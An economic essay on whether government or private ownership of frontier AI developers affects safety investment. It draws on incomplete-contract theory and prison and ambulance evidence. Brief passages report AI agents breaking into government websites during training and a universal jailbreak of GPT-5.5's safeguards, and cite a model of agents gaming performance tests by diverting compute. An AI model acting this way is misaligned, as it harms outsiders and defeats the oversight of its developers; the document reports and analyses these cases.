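# Public versus private ownership of frontier AI developers and its effect on safety investment

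## What ownership means and who owns frontier AI developers

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the few developers who build them. In the United States the leading developers are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Each decides its own safety investment, meaning the money, computing power and staff time it uses, and the delay it accepts, to make harm from its models less likely. Since 2025 politicians, commentators and some of the companies themselves have suggested that the US government should hold shares in these firms or take them over. This raises the question of whether a government owner would invest more in safety than private shareholders do. Economists developed a theory for this kind of question in the 1980s and 1990s, with coal mines and prisons in mind. The theory starts from a case in which the owner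 makes no difference.

### When ownership makes no difference

In a hypothetical example, a government wants an AI model that costs $500 million to build, and a thorough search for dangerous behaviour costs another $20 million. The government values the model at $900 million with the search and $800 million without it, because skipping the search adds $100 million of expected harm. If the government runs its own laboratory, it orders the search and gains $380 million after costs.

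Now suppose the government hires a company instead, and promises $900 million for a model that has been through the search and $800 million for one that has not. The company's profit is $380 million if it searches and $300 million if it doesn't, so it searches. If several companies that all know the costs compete for the contract, they will bid up to about $380 million, which goes to the government. The public ends up with the same model, the same search and the same $380 million.

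David Sappington and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general version of this in 1987, called the Fundamental Privatization Theorem. In their model, the government pays the producer the full social value of what it delivers and auctions off the right to produce. If the bidders compete, have the same information about costs and are risk-neutral, the government loses nothing by leaving production to a private firm. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) open *The Proper Scope of Government* with a broader form of the same point. If a politician could write a complete contract with either public employees or a private supplier, the outcome would be the same, even when workers can hide how hard they try or what they know.

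Any difference that ownership makes has to come from what contracts leave out. A government that can describe and check the safety work it wants can make that work profitable for companies, or write bonuses for it into public employees' contracts. It is therefore not enough to argue, as people often do, that companies care only about profit or that public employees have no reason to try hard.

### What contracts leave out

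*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's (2017) Nobel lecture, defines a complete contract as one that covers everything that can ever happen. Real contracts are what economists call incomplete. They are vague in places and omit things that turn out to matter, because the parties could not foresee them, describe them or prove them in court. Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long-term coal contract. The parties want pure coal but cannot list every impurity in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, but the contract does not mention it, and coal with a lot of ash is cheaper to mine.

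An AI contract would have similar gaps. A government that bought access to a model in 2024 might have specified tests of what the model writes, but it would probably not have included a clause on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) breaking into its websites. OpenAI's agents reportedly did this (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

When a contract doesn't settle how an asset will be used, someone still has to decide. Hart and Sanford Grossman called the right to make that decision the residual control right, and they proposed defining ownership as holding it. The owner of a coal mine may therefore keep digging ashy coal unless a contract forbids it, and the owner of an AI developer may likewise decide when to start training. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training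 its next model, the long first stage of training, by six weeks. Anthropic's own leadership made that decision and could have chosen not to delay.

An owner's decision need not be final, because the other side can pay the owner to change it. Suppose that a model starts to behave in training in a way that no contract covers, and that stopping the training would cost $20 million and spare the public $100 million of expected harm. A government that owns the laboratory orders the stop and bears the $20 million cost. A government that doesn't own it has to pay the owner to stop. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny assume that the two sides split the gain from such a deal equally, which here makes the price $60 million, the $20 million cost plus half of the $80 million gain. The training stops either way, but ownership changes who pays, and therefore what each side finds worth doing beforehand. In Hart's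 formal models, all the inefficiency comes from those earlier choices.

That result assumes that both sides see the gap equally well, which is a lot to assume for AI, because an official may learn of the danger only after the company has continued training despite it, when it is too late to pay the company to avoid it.

The power plant can protect itself by buying the mine. It can then order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. But the manager, now an employee, needs permission to act on her ideas, and her boss can demand part of the gain, so she has less reason to come up with them. A safety researcher with an idea for a better test would be in the same position in a state-owned laboratory, meaning a developer over which a government holds the residual control rights.

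The theory also depends on non-contractible quality, which buyer and seller may both be able to see but no court could verify. In a prison, this might be how well the operator trains the guards and how safe the prisoners are. At an AI developer, it might be whether the staff who search for dangerous behaviour really try to find it or just work through a checklist.

If a court in the example above can establish that a search took place but not that it was done properly, the company collects $900 million either way, so it saves the $20 million by searching carelessly. Bidders foresee this and offer up to $400 million for the contract, so the government pays a net $500 million for a model worth $800 million. That leaves it $300 million ahead instead of $380 million. With its own laboratory, the government could still gain the $380 million if its officials notice a careless search and want to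 stop it. The comparison depends heavily on that condition and on the formal model of why a private owner cuts such corners.

The 1997 paper points out that any regulation can be read as an incomplete contract, and vice versa. A safety law limits which decisions are left to the owner without changing who the owner is. The paper also separates ownership from competition, since several state-owned firms can compete with one another and a private firm can be a monopoly. So if the worry is that AI companies are racing each other, nationalising one of them would not end the race, but merging all of them into a single private company would.

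### Forms of ownership

An ordinary share combines a claim on profit with a vote, but the two can be separated. Hart uses the example of a mine that needs money from an investor. He argues that a share of future profit may not be enough to attract the investor, because the manager could pay herself a huge salary or adopt a strategy the investor dislikes, and no contract will rule out every such move. The investor may therefore want votes as well. For this reason, the table lists control and profit separately.

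| Form | Who holds residual control | Who receives the profit | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company | The shareholders with most of the votes, acting through the board | Shareholders | Meta |
| Public benefit corporation (a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns) | The directors, and whoever has the right to appoint them | Shareholders | Anthropic |
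| Minority state stake | The private shareholders, unless the state's votes tip the balance | Shareholders, including the state | US government's holding in Intel |
| Special veto share ("golden share") | The private owners, except that the state can block certain decisions | Private owners | U.S. Steel |
| Government-owned, contractor-run facility | The contractor, for the length of its contract and wherever the contract has gaps | Contractor, through its fee | State prison with a private operator |
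| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | No leading US developer |
| State laboratory built from scratch | The government | The government | No leading US developer |

In the contractor-run row, the contractor holds residual control even though the government owns the building. Hart and colleagues argue that the right to use a facility matters more than the title to it, so a company that buys the right to run a state prison for some years holds residual control for those years. In practice, the company's control depends heavily on how many decisions the contract reserves for the government.

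Full nationalisation and a new state laboratory would put control in the same hands, but nationalisation brings an existing company's models, computers and contracts, while a new laboratory has to acquire them. Neither is certain to bring the staff. Hart notes that buying a mine is worth little if its manager is indispensable, because she keeps her bargaining power as an employee. A government that seized an AI company could be in the same position with a few dozen researchers.

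Control can also shift with circumstances. Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed in 1992 that it can be best to let the manager decide in good times and the investor in bad ones. Hart reports that Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found such terms in venture capital contracts, with investors taking over the board if earnings fall below a set level. A government could in principle hold similar rights over an AI developer that take effect only in a defined emergency. But these rights would not cover emergencies that nobody had defined, and residual control is valuable precisely because it does.

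### Who owns the developers now

Private shareholders own the leading American developers, but very few people hold most of the votes. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a majority of the votes through a special class of shares. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in the same way. xAI became part of SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls, in early 2026. The provider in the 1997 model is a single manager who owns the facility, which is closer to these companies than the usual picture of a firm with thousands of anonymous shareholders.

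OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations with unusual charters that give a nonprofit foundation (at OpenAI) and a trust (at Anthropic) a say over the board. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft about 27 per cent, though later funding rounds have changed those figures. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. In China, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, also began as private companies.

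### Proposals for public stakes and nationalisation

The Trump administration began taking stakes in companies in 2025, and most of the money went to the chipmaker Intel, in which the government invested $8.9 billion that August. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the government received 9.9 per cent of the common stock and no board seat. Intel announced at the time that the government would vote with its board on most matters. By late 2026 the government had stakes in 41 companies, according to a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Congress did not vote on these stakes, though it had approved earlier ones, such as those in banks in 2008.

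OpenAI wanted a similar arrangement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, first raised the idea with the administration in early 2025, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). In April 2026 the company publicly called for a "public wealth fund", and in June the talks were reported in the news. Under the version that emerged in July, OpenAI would give up 5 per cent of its shares, worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation, and Anthropic, Google and Meta would give up the same proportion. *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* (Ziady, 2026) compared the proposed fund to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth, and noted that the plan might need an act of Congress.

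This is a plan for sharing money. Neither Ziady nor Avcioglu describes a board seat or a veto, and a 5 per cent holding would seldom decide a vote anyway. If OpenAI considered a pause that would cost its shareholders $1 billion, a fund with 5 per cent would lose $50 million and have no more right to order the pause than the government had without the stake. If anything, the stake would give officials a small reason to hope that the pause doesn't happen.

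In June, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill for a one-time 50 per cent tax, payable in shares of the largest AI companies, with the returns funding payments to citizens. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, the government would also get voting rights and board seats. With half the votes, it could block any shareholder resolution, and it would usually win if the other half were split among many holders. At a company with two classes of share, its voting power would depend on which class it received.

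Others proposed taking over the companies entirely. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued in *The Guardian* in August that the United States should consider nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if they proved commercially unviable, since the laboratories would be valuable to the public even if the business failed (summarised in InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне*, 2026). In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Ackerman called for nationalisation without waiting for a failure, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. After readers took him to be proposing a rescue, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriation. Both proposals would move residual control, but Schneier and Sanders would do so only once investors had given up, which might be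 long after the important safety decisions had been made.

On the other side, Adam Thierer wrote in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every big technological revolution produces demands for central management or state ownership in the name of safety, jobs or fairness. That pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show whether the demand is wrong this time. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News, more specifically, that a government with shares is a referee with a stake in one of the teams. His objection applies to a 5 per cent holding as much as to full ownership, and perhaps more, because a small shareholder has the conflict of interest without the control.

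Donald Trump told *TIME* in an interview published on 1 October that he would not nationalise the laboratories. Asked about taking shares in them, he said "I might", and cited what the government had made on Intel. Stan reported that Anthropic and the administration denied having discussed a stake. By the end of the year, none of the government holdings that CBS News described was in a frontier AI developer. It was still undecided whether the government would take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. DeHaven expected the Democrats, who had won control of Congress in the November elections, to investigate the existing stakes in 2027.

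Meanwhile, the government had been exercising control over AI developers without owning them. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off access to its most advanced models to comply with an export-control directive, and got permission to restore it at the end of the month. Ziady reported that the White House had also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the law should give the government authority to block training runs and releases. That would take two of the industry's most important decisions away from the owners without changing who holds the shares. There was still no new law by then, eleven weeks after his first essay calling for oversight.

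## Why a private owner cuts costs at the expense of safety

In the earlier example, a company saved $20 million by searching its AI model carelessly. Hart and colleagues built their 1997 economic model to work out how far an owner will go to make savings of this kind. In their model, a private owner also has a stronger reason than a public owner to find improvements, so either type of ownership can turn out better.

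### The model

A government needs a service from a single facility run by one manager. A private manager owns the facility and sells the service to the government, while a public manager is a government employee. In both cases, a contract fixes the price (or wage) for a basic version of the service.

The manager can then put effort into two things. Effort *e* goes into finding ways to save money. It lowers costs by c(e), but it also lowers the value of the service to the public by b(e). This effort leads to quality shading, meaning savings that lower quality without breaking the contract. Effort *i* goes into finding improvements, which raise the value of the service by β(i), net of the cost of carrying them out. Everything is in dollars, and a unit of effort costs the manager one dollar.

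The original contract can't specify either kind of effort, so it can't reward or punish it. The two sides can still renegotiate once the ideas exist, and they again split the gain equally. The gain is measured against what would happen without a new deal, which depends on who owns the facility.

A private owner can cut costs without anyone's permission. He keeps the whole saving, c(e), and the government bears the loss, b(e). The government won't pay him to refrain, because Hart and colleagues assume that the loss is never larger than the saving (a larger loss raises different problems), so he would ask for at least as much as the cut costs the public. The owner gets only half the gain from an improvement, β(i)/2, because the government is the only customer and he earns nothing from the improvement until it agrees to pay.

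A public manager needs approval for both kinds of change, so he and the government bargain over the net gain c(e) − b(e) + β(i). The government could also hire someone else to carry out his idea, but it would lose a fraction λ (lambda) of the idea's value. This fraction ranges from 1, when nobody else can use the idea, to 0, when anybody can and the manager has no bargaining power. In general, he gets λ/2 of the net gain.

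Each manager adds effort until the last dollar of it earns him exactly one dollar. In the conditions below, c′ is the extra saving from one more dollar of effort, b′ is the extra damage, and β′ is the extra improvement.

| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private ownership | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public ownership | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

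The private owner's condition leaves out the damage b′. The public manager's condition includes it, but he gets at most half of any gain, so he has little reason to look for savings, even harmless ones.

### When each owner does better

Two propositions follow from the table. Under Proposition 1, a private owner puts too much effort into cutting costs and too little into improving quality. Under Proposition 2, a public manager puts too little into both. He never works harder on improvements than a private owner would, and he works as hard only if he is irreplaceable. In this model, the advantage of public ownership is that it cuts costs less. The model does not support the expectation that a state-owned laboratory would come up with more safety ideas because it doesn't need a profit.

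Under Proposition 3, private ownership is better in two cases. In the first, cost cutting hardly harms the quality of the service, as with rubbish collection. In the second, there is little cost to cut and the public manager is easy to replace, so only improvements to the service matter. Hart and colleagues also favour private firms for weapons, even though cost cutting could do serious damage, because a buyer can write performance tests into the contract and new designs are very valuable.

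Under Proposition 4, public ownership is better when the damage from cost cutting is nearly as large as the saving and either the public manager is nearly irreplaceable or there is little to gain from improvements. If neither of the last two conditions holds, the public may lose more from forgone improvements than it gains from avoiding the cuts.

Finally, Proposition 5 shows that costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality can be lower or higher, because a private owner's improvements may raise quality more than his cost cuts lower it. If the model left out improvements, private ownership would always mean a cheaper and worse service, which is how critics of privatisation usually describe it.

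Hart and colleagues expect the same excessive cost cutting when shareholders and managers are different people, since the two groups can share the savings. The effect on improvements is less clear. A hired manager may be harder to replace in a company with scattered shareholders than in a government agency, which would strengthen his incentive to make improvements, but he has to share the reward with the shareholders as well as the customer.

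### A worked example

Suppose that c = 2√e, b = 2d√e and β = 2g√i, with all amounts in units of $10 million. Each dollar saved lowers quality by *d* dollars, and *g* measures the room for improvement. The marginal saving c′ is 1/√e, so a private owner stops at e = 1, regardless of the damage to quality. The social optimum is e = (1 − d)², and the public manager stops where √e = λ(1 − d)/2. For quality improvements, √i is g at the social optimum, g/2 under private ownership and λg/2 under public ownership.

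With d = 0.5 and g = 1, the results in millions of dollars are these:

| | Effort on cuts | Costs saved | Quality lost | Effort on improvements | Quality gained | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social optimum | 2.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 12.5 |
| Private ownership | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2.5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Public, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Public, λ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 5.5 |

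The private owner spends $10 million to find savings of $20 million that cost the public $10 million in quality, so the net gain is zero. A public laboratory does better than this if its manager is irreplaceable, but worse if its manager is half replaceable, because it then loses so many improvements.

The total gain is 1 − 2d + ¾g² under private ownership and (λ − λ²/4) × [(1 − d)² + g²] under public ownership. If λ = 1, the factor before the bracket is ¾, so the g² terms cancel when the two are compared. Public ownership then gives the larger gain when ¾(1 − d)² > 1 − 2d, which simplifies to (3d − 1)(d + 1) > 0, or *d* above 1/3. If λ = 0.5 and g = 1, the condition becomes 7d² + 18d − 14 > 0, and *d* has to be above about 0.63. With λ still at 0.5, the threshold rises with the room for improvement, *g*. It is about 0.43 when g = 0, and when *g* is above about 1.8, private ownership gives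 the larger gain at every *d* up to 1.

These thresholds value a dollar saved the same as a dollar of quality. With λ = 0.5 and g = 1, someone who cares only about safety would prefer private ownership only while *d* is below about 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.63, the public laboratory is safer, but the private one is better overall because it costs so much less to run. If λ = 1, the public laboratory has higher quality at any *d*, because both laboratories make the same improvements and the public one makes fewer cuts.

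The damage function in this example departs from the paper, where Hart and colleagues assume that b is convex, meaning that each further cut does at least as much damage as the one before. Here the damage per dollar of effort falls, in step with the saving. If b is 2de instead, which is convex and does the same damage at e = 1, public ownership with λ = 1 wins once *d* exceeds about 0.21. So the example is somewhat kind to private owners. (The paper's own assumptions don't quite fit together. If savings dry up as effort grows and the damage per dollar never falls, the damage must eventually exceed the saving, which the authors rule out. Their Proposition 4 uses a damage function close to the one here.)

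### Cuts and improvements at an AI developer

At an AI developer, effort *e* covers any decision to save money, time or computing power by doing less safety work. Shorter testing is the most visible example. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a *Financial Times* report from April 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months and its later model o3 for only days. People involved described the testing as less thorough and short of resources, and sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

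A shorter test isn't always worse, since testers who automate their work may search as well in a week as they used to in a month. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether a shortened test has got worse, so the quality of testing is non-contractible.

Even a capable outside tester may be unable to properly test the final product. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from helping with cyberattacks. After six hours of expert work, it found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past them. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, as it was entitled to do.

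OpenAI says it gives outside testers early versions of its models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in several cases, the model's written reasoning. No law clearly requires it to do so. Still, the owner decides how much access testers get and could give them less next time without breaking a contract.

Monitoring is even harder to observe from outside, because much of it covers models that only the developer's staff use. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Gioino (2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*) that companies had often not switched on their internal safeguards. This is their account rather than a measurement, and some safeguards may not have been ready. But customers don't pay for monitoring they never see, so it's a natural place to cut costs.

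The third obvious saving is in safety staff and computing power. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. She called investment in safety a rounding error next to the money spent on making the systems more powerful. Headcounts are a crude measure, since engineers with other job titles may do safety work, and a small team could have a large share of the computing power.

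Computing power at least leaves records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers log the purpose of every job on their chips and publish the totals. In their illustration, research on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's computing power once the company agrees to slow down. They concede that a determined cheater could defeat their basic method, but argue that further checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

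If each project's computing use can be measured reliably, a government could require by contract or law that a company use a minimum share of its computing power for safety research. Someone would have to separate safety research from other work that isn't capabilities research, such as serving customers. Under such a rule, the company could no longer save money by moving chips away from safety. It could still give the chips to its weakest researchers, because a log shows how much computing power a project used but very little about whether the project was any good.

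Effort *i* corresponds to the search for better safety methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A company earns money from a safety method if the method also improves the product, as this one did. Other methods, such as ways of catching a model that is trying to deceive its developers, may do little for sales. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring AI developers, argues that safety research has high upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to others who can use the results. The inventor's share of the benefit may then be well below the half that the 1997 model gives a private owner.

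*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a similar problem with the tests that developers use to compare AI models. In its model, the producer of a test captures only part of the value of making it accurate, and therefore invests too little in accuracy. Neither paper compares private researchers with government ones. A state laboratory could publish its methods without worrying about rivals, but under the 1997 model its staff would still have weak reasons to invent them.

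The damage from cost cutting (*d*) and the gains from innovation (*g*) are hard to quantify for AI, but both may well be large. Hart and colleagues say that in health care, cost cutting can do enormous damage and innovation brings enormous gains, and they do not conclude which form of ownership is better. In such cases, it matters a great deal whether customers can judge quality.

### What customers can judge

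In the model, the government is the only buyer, whereas AI companies sell to millions of people and businesses. Hart and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, where customers buy the service directly and can judge its quality, and there is perfect competition at every level of quality. A company that cuts quality then has to lower its price by the full amount of the damage, and it can charge the full value of any improvement. It therefore makes the socially best choice, and a public manager can only do worse. Hart and colleagues find these assumptions plausible for schools but probably wrong for hospitals, whose patients often can't tell whether the hospital withheld care to save money.

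AI lies somewhere in between. In the worked example, suppose customers notice a share *s* of the lost quality and pay less by the value of what they notice, with everything else unchanged. The private owner's condition becomes c′ − sb′ = 1, so he stops cutting costs at √e = 1 − sd. Private ownership is then worse than a public laboratory with an irreplaceable manager only when *d* exceeds 1/(3 − 2s). This threshold is 1/3, as before, if customers notice none of the damage, 1/2 if they notice half, and 1 if they notice all of it. So the case for public ownership may be strong for some kinds of safety and weak for others, even at the same company.

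Users can judge some qualities of a product by using it. One example is sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users and agreeing with them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who unknowingly got a more sycophantic chatbot found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the standard version, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it for a future task. The effects are tiny, but they point against the fear that companies can win customers by making their models flatter people more.

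People will also pay for protection they can't check themselves if someone vouches for it. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants bid for a label that guaranteed their data would not leak, and the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. But the label removed all doubt, which the paper notes real labels may be unable to do. An AI company, for example, could not honestly guarantee that its model will never behave dangerously.

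The consumer market for AI assistants is far from perfectly competitive. In a survey reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 58 per cent of respondents used ChatGPT as their main assistant and 25 per cent used Google's Gemini. But 86 per cent had used ChatGPT in the past month and 77 per cent had used Gemini, so many people already have an alternative if their main assistant gets worse in a way they notice.

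### What business customers pay for

Many AI models reach the public through other companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a single AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly. But the agencies will pay more for a model that causes fewer of these losses, so the provider has a reason to make it safer.

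The game has four steps. The provider decides how much safety training to do, measured by the amount of data it collects. It then bargains with each agency over a fee. Each agency adds safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for travellers.

In slightly simplified notation, accidents cost an agency h/Nᵗ for every unit it sells, where N is the total amount of safety data and t is how quickly more data helps. Each unit of data costs p, and a one-dollar rise in the cost of each unit sold reduces the agency's profit by A dollars. The agency then chooses N to minimise Ah/Nᵗ + pN. When t = 1, the solution is N = √(Ah/p), so accidents that cost the agency four times as much lead to twice as much safety data.

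The quantity *h* includes only an accident's costs to the agency, such as lost customers and penalties. It leaves out harm to anyone who can neither take their business elsewhere nor get a penalty imposed, so that harm does not increase safety training. The provider's incentives also depend on *h*, because its fees come out of the agencies' gains.

The provider also tends to do less safety work than would maximise the industry's profits, because it receives only part of what that work is worth to the agencies. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a flat subscription, and provides general data whose benefit to the agencies is proportional to the square root of the amount. Tsoy's formulas then imply that it collects a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit, given how the agencies respond. As long as the agencies still do some training themselves, they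 make up the difference, though at greater expense. The shortfall is more worrying where customers can't make it up. A travel agency could teach a chatbot about cancellation rules, but it can't check whether the model would help someone attack a power grid.

In this model, agencies invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profits, because a safer chatbot takes customers from rivals. But competition also shrinks the profits that accidents put at risk, so adding agencies can reduce total safety training. Several competing providers would lower fees but leave safety about the same, so ChatGPT's dominance isn't the main problem, at least in this model.

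Tsoy also considers making the provider liable. If a regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, the provider passes it back through higher fees and safety doesn't change. New liability increases safety investment if training can prevent most of the relevant accidents. If it can't, the liability mainly makes the business less profitable, and the companies invest less.

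Tsoy restricts the analysis to what the paper calls "lower-impact errors", whose frequency falls predictably as training data increase, and leaves out catastrophic risks. That is a reasonable choice for a model about chatbots, but it means the results don't carry over to the harms that mainly motivate proposals to nationalise AI companies.

### Harms that fall outside the sale

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread thinly, arrive late or are hard to trace to their source, and many of the potential harms fall on third parties. One of its examples is sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. The customer who makes such imagery may be getting what he wants, so informing customers better wouldn't prevent the harm.

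The following table combines these findings. The last two rows are judgements about who pays and who suffers rather than experimental results.

| Safety property | Can the customer judge it? | Who suffers if it fails? | Does the sale reward it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't flatter | Yes, by using it | The user | Yes, slightly |
| Personal data don't leak | Only if someone credible guarantees it | The user | Yes, with a guarantee |
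| A firm's chatbot gives sound advice | Largely, from complaints | The firm and its customers | Yes, up to what accidents cost the firm |
| The model won't make sexual images of real people | Yes, but some customers want them | Third parties | Hardly, unless there are fines or a scandal |
| Agents don't attack outsiders during training | No, since nobody has bought the model yet | Third parties | Hardly, unless there are fines or a scandal |

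In the terms of the example, *s* is fairly high in the first three rows and close to zero in the last two. In those last two, a private AI developer behaves much like the prison operator in Hart and colleagues' model, except that a government pays the prison operator.

A scandal can drive away customers who were never at risk themselves and prompt regulators to act, so *s* is probably above zero even for third-party harms. But reputational pressure works only if people find out about the harm and can tell which company was responsible, and the report's point about hard-to-trace harms suggests that often they won't.

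*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies a harm that is spread across the whole economy. Companies give computing capacity to AI agents, which use some of it for things the companies don't want, such as passing a performance test without doing the work. Each company loses useful work this way, so it has some reason to care. But the more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Each company is too small to affect that probability noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution. In the basic version of the model, companies can then buy too much AI capacity, though in a version with two industries, one of them buys too little.

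In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, which makes their AI agents less inclined to divert capacity. It doesn't always help if every company verifies more, because wages then rise, useful work by the AI becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their reason to divert capacity. It does help if all companies move a little money from AI capacity to verification at the same time, but no single company would gain by doing so alone, even if its customers judged its own products perfectly. The evidence for the size of these effects is thin, since Pinter took the parameter values from AI models' estimates, and the central estimates implied little diversion for now.

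## Prisons, ambulances and hospitals under public and private operators

The size of such effects in AI is still mostly guesswork. But governments have long bought some services from public and private operators side by side, which has let economists measure quality shading.

### Prisons

Hart and colleagues reviewed the evidence on prisons available in the mid-1990s. Private prisons held about 3 per cent of American prisoners and cost perhaps 10 per cent less per prisoner than public ones. Most of the difference came from wages, since guards in public prisons earned about 15 per cent more and labour made up two-thirds of the cost.

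Prison contracts could draw on 463 standards from the American Correctional Association, which covered even the number of calories in prisoners' meals. But the standard on force let guards use it "only as a last resort" in situations such as self-defence or preventing escapes, which left a lot to their judgement. New guards had to have 120 hours of training, but almost nothing covered the quality of the training or the guards. A company could therefore save money on its guards without breaking its contract.

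In Tennessee, state officials compared a private prison with two public ones over fifteen months. The private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, compared with 21 and 51 at the public prisons, and 30 uses of force, compared with 4 and 6. The officials still rated all three as very good, and played down the gap because the prisons might have reported injuries differently. They may have been right, since a prison that records minor injuries can report more than an equally safe prison that doesn't.

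ESMOR, another private operator, won the contract for an immigration detention centre in New Jersey with a low bid that assumed low wages. It hired guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, as the contract allowed, but broke the contract by giving them too little training. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. Gaps in the contract only partly explain this failure, because the immigration service could have done more to enforce the contract.

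By contrast, a survey of three women's prisons in New Mexico suggested that quality was better at the private one. Hart and colleagues found no systematic evidence either way, but thought their model made a plausible case against private prisons, especially maximum-security ones.

None of these comparisons rules out that the companies received different prisoners. *Impacts of Private Prison Contracting on Inmate Time Served and Recidivism* (Mukherjee, 2021) addresses this problem using data from Mississippi. The state required private prisons to be at least 10 per cent cheaper per day and filled their beds first. Whenever a private prison opened or expanded, the state filled it within two weeks. A prisoner's chance of going to one therefore depended partly on how many private beds happened to open during his sentence. Mukherjee used these openings to study 26,593 sentences that began between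 1996 and 2004, about 19 per cent of which included time in a private prison.

Mukherjee estimates that prisoners sent to a private prison served an extra 90 days, although the margin of error runs from about 40 to 140 days. The state paid private operators a daily fee for each occupied bed. A parole board decided when to release prisoners, partly on the basis of misconduct records supplied by the prisons. In private prisons, 46 per cent of prisoners had at least one recorded violation, compared with 18 per cent in public prisons. The gap shrinks to between 9 and 14 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the prisoners. Mukherjee couldn't use the prison openings to study misconduct, because the misconduct data start in 2000, after most of them. So the remaining gap might reflect unmeasured differences between prisoners, harsher conditions, or public guards who let violations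 pass.

The extra days had no clear effect on reoffending. She estimates that private prisons raised the share of prisoners who committed another felony within three years by 1.7 percentage points, but the true effect could range from a fall of 5.7 points to a rise of 9.1.

Mukherjee calculates that the longer stays cancelled about half of the saving from private prisons, but the loss may be larger. Prisoners who went to private prisons served 2.65 years on average, and the extra 90 days are about 9 per cent of that. In her model, a 10 per cent discount disappears once the extra days reach 10 per cent of the time served.

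The private owner in the 1997 model gains by cutting costs, whereas the Mississippi operators gained extra revenue because their contract paid them for something the state wanted less of. A fixed annual fee, which is roughly how Stockholm pays for its ambulances, would remove that incentive.

### Ambulances in Stockholm

Patients in Stockholm can't choose their ambulance. Dispatchers send one based on distance and availability, regardless of who owns it. The public operator, a county-owned company, worked alongside three private firms at first and two later.

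*The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms* (Knutsson and Tyrefors, 2022) analyses 1.08 million ambulance call-outs between 2009 and 2016, of which private firms handled almost 60 per cent. Private ambulances mostly served the suburbs, where patients were younger, so the paper compares patients who called from the same small area, about 190 by 140 metres. Within an area, the choice of ambulance depended largely on which one was free and nearby. Of 36 patient characteristics from before the ambulance arrived, such as age and earlier diagnoses, only two differed significantly, about as many as chance would produce.

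| Outcome | Did the contract cover it? | Private ambulances compared with public ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond to a call | Yes, with fines for delays | 8 seconds faster (about 8 per cent) |
| Time to reach the patient | The county monitored it but set no fine | 61 seconds faster (about 8 per cent) |
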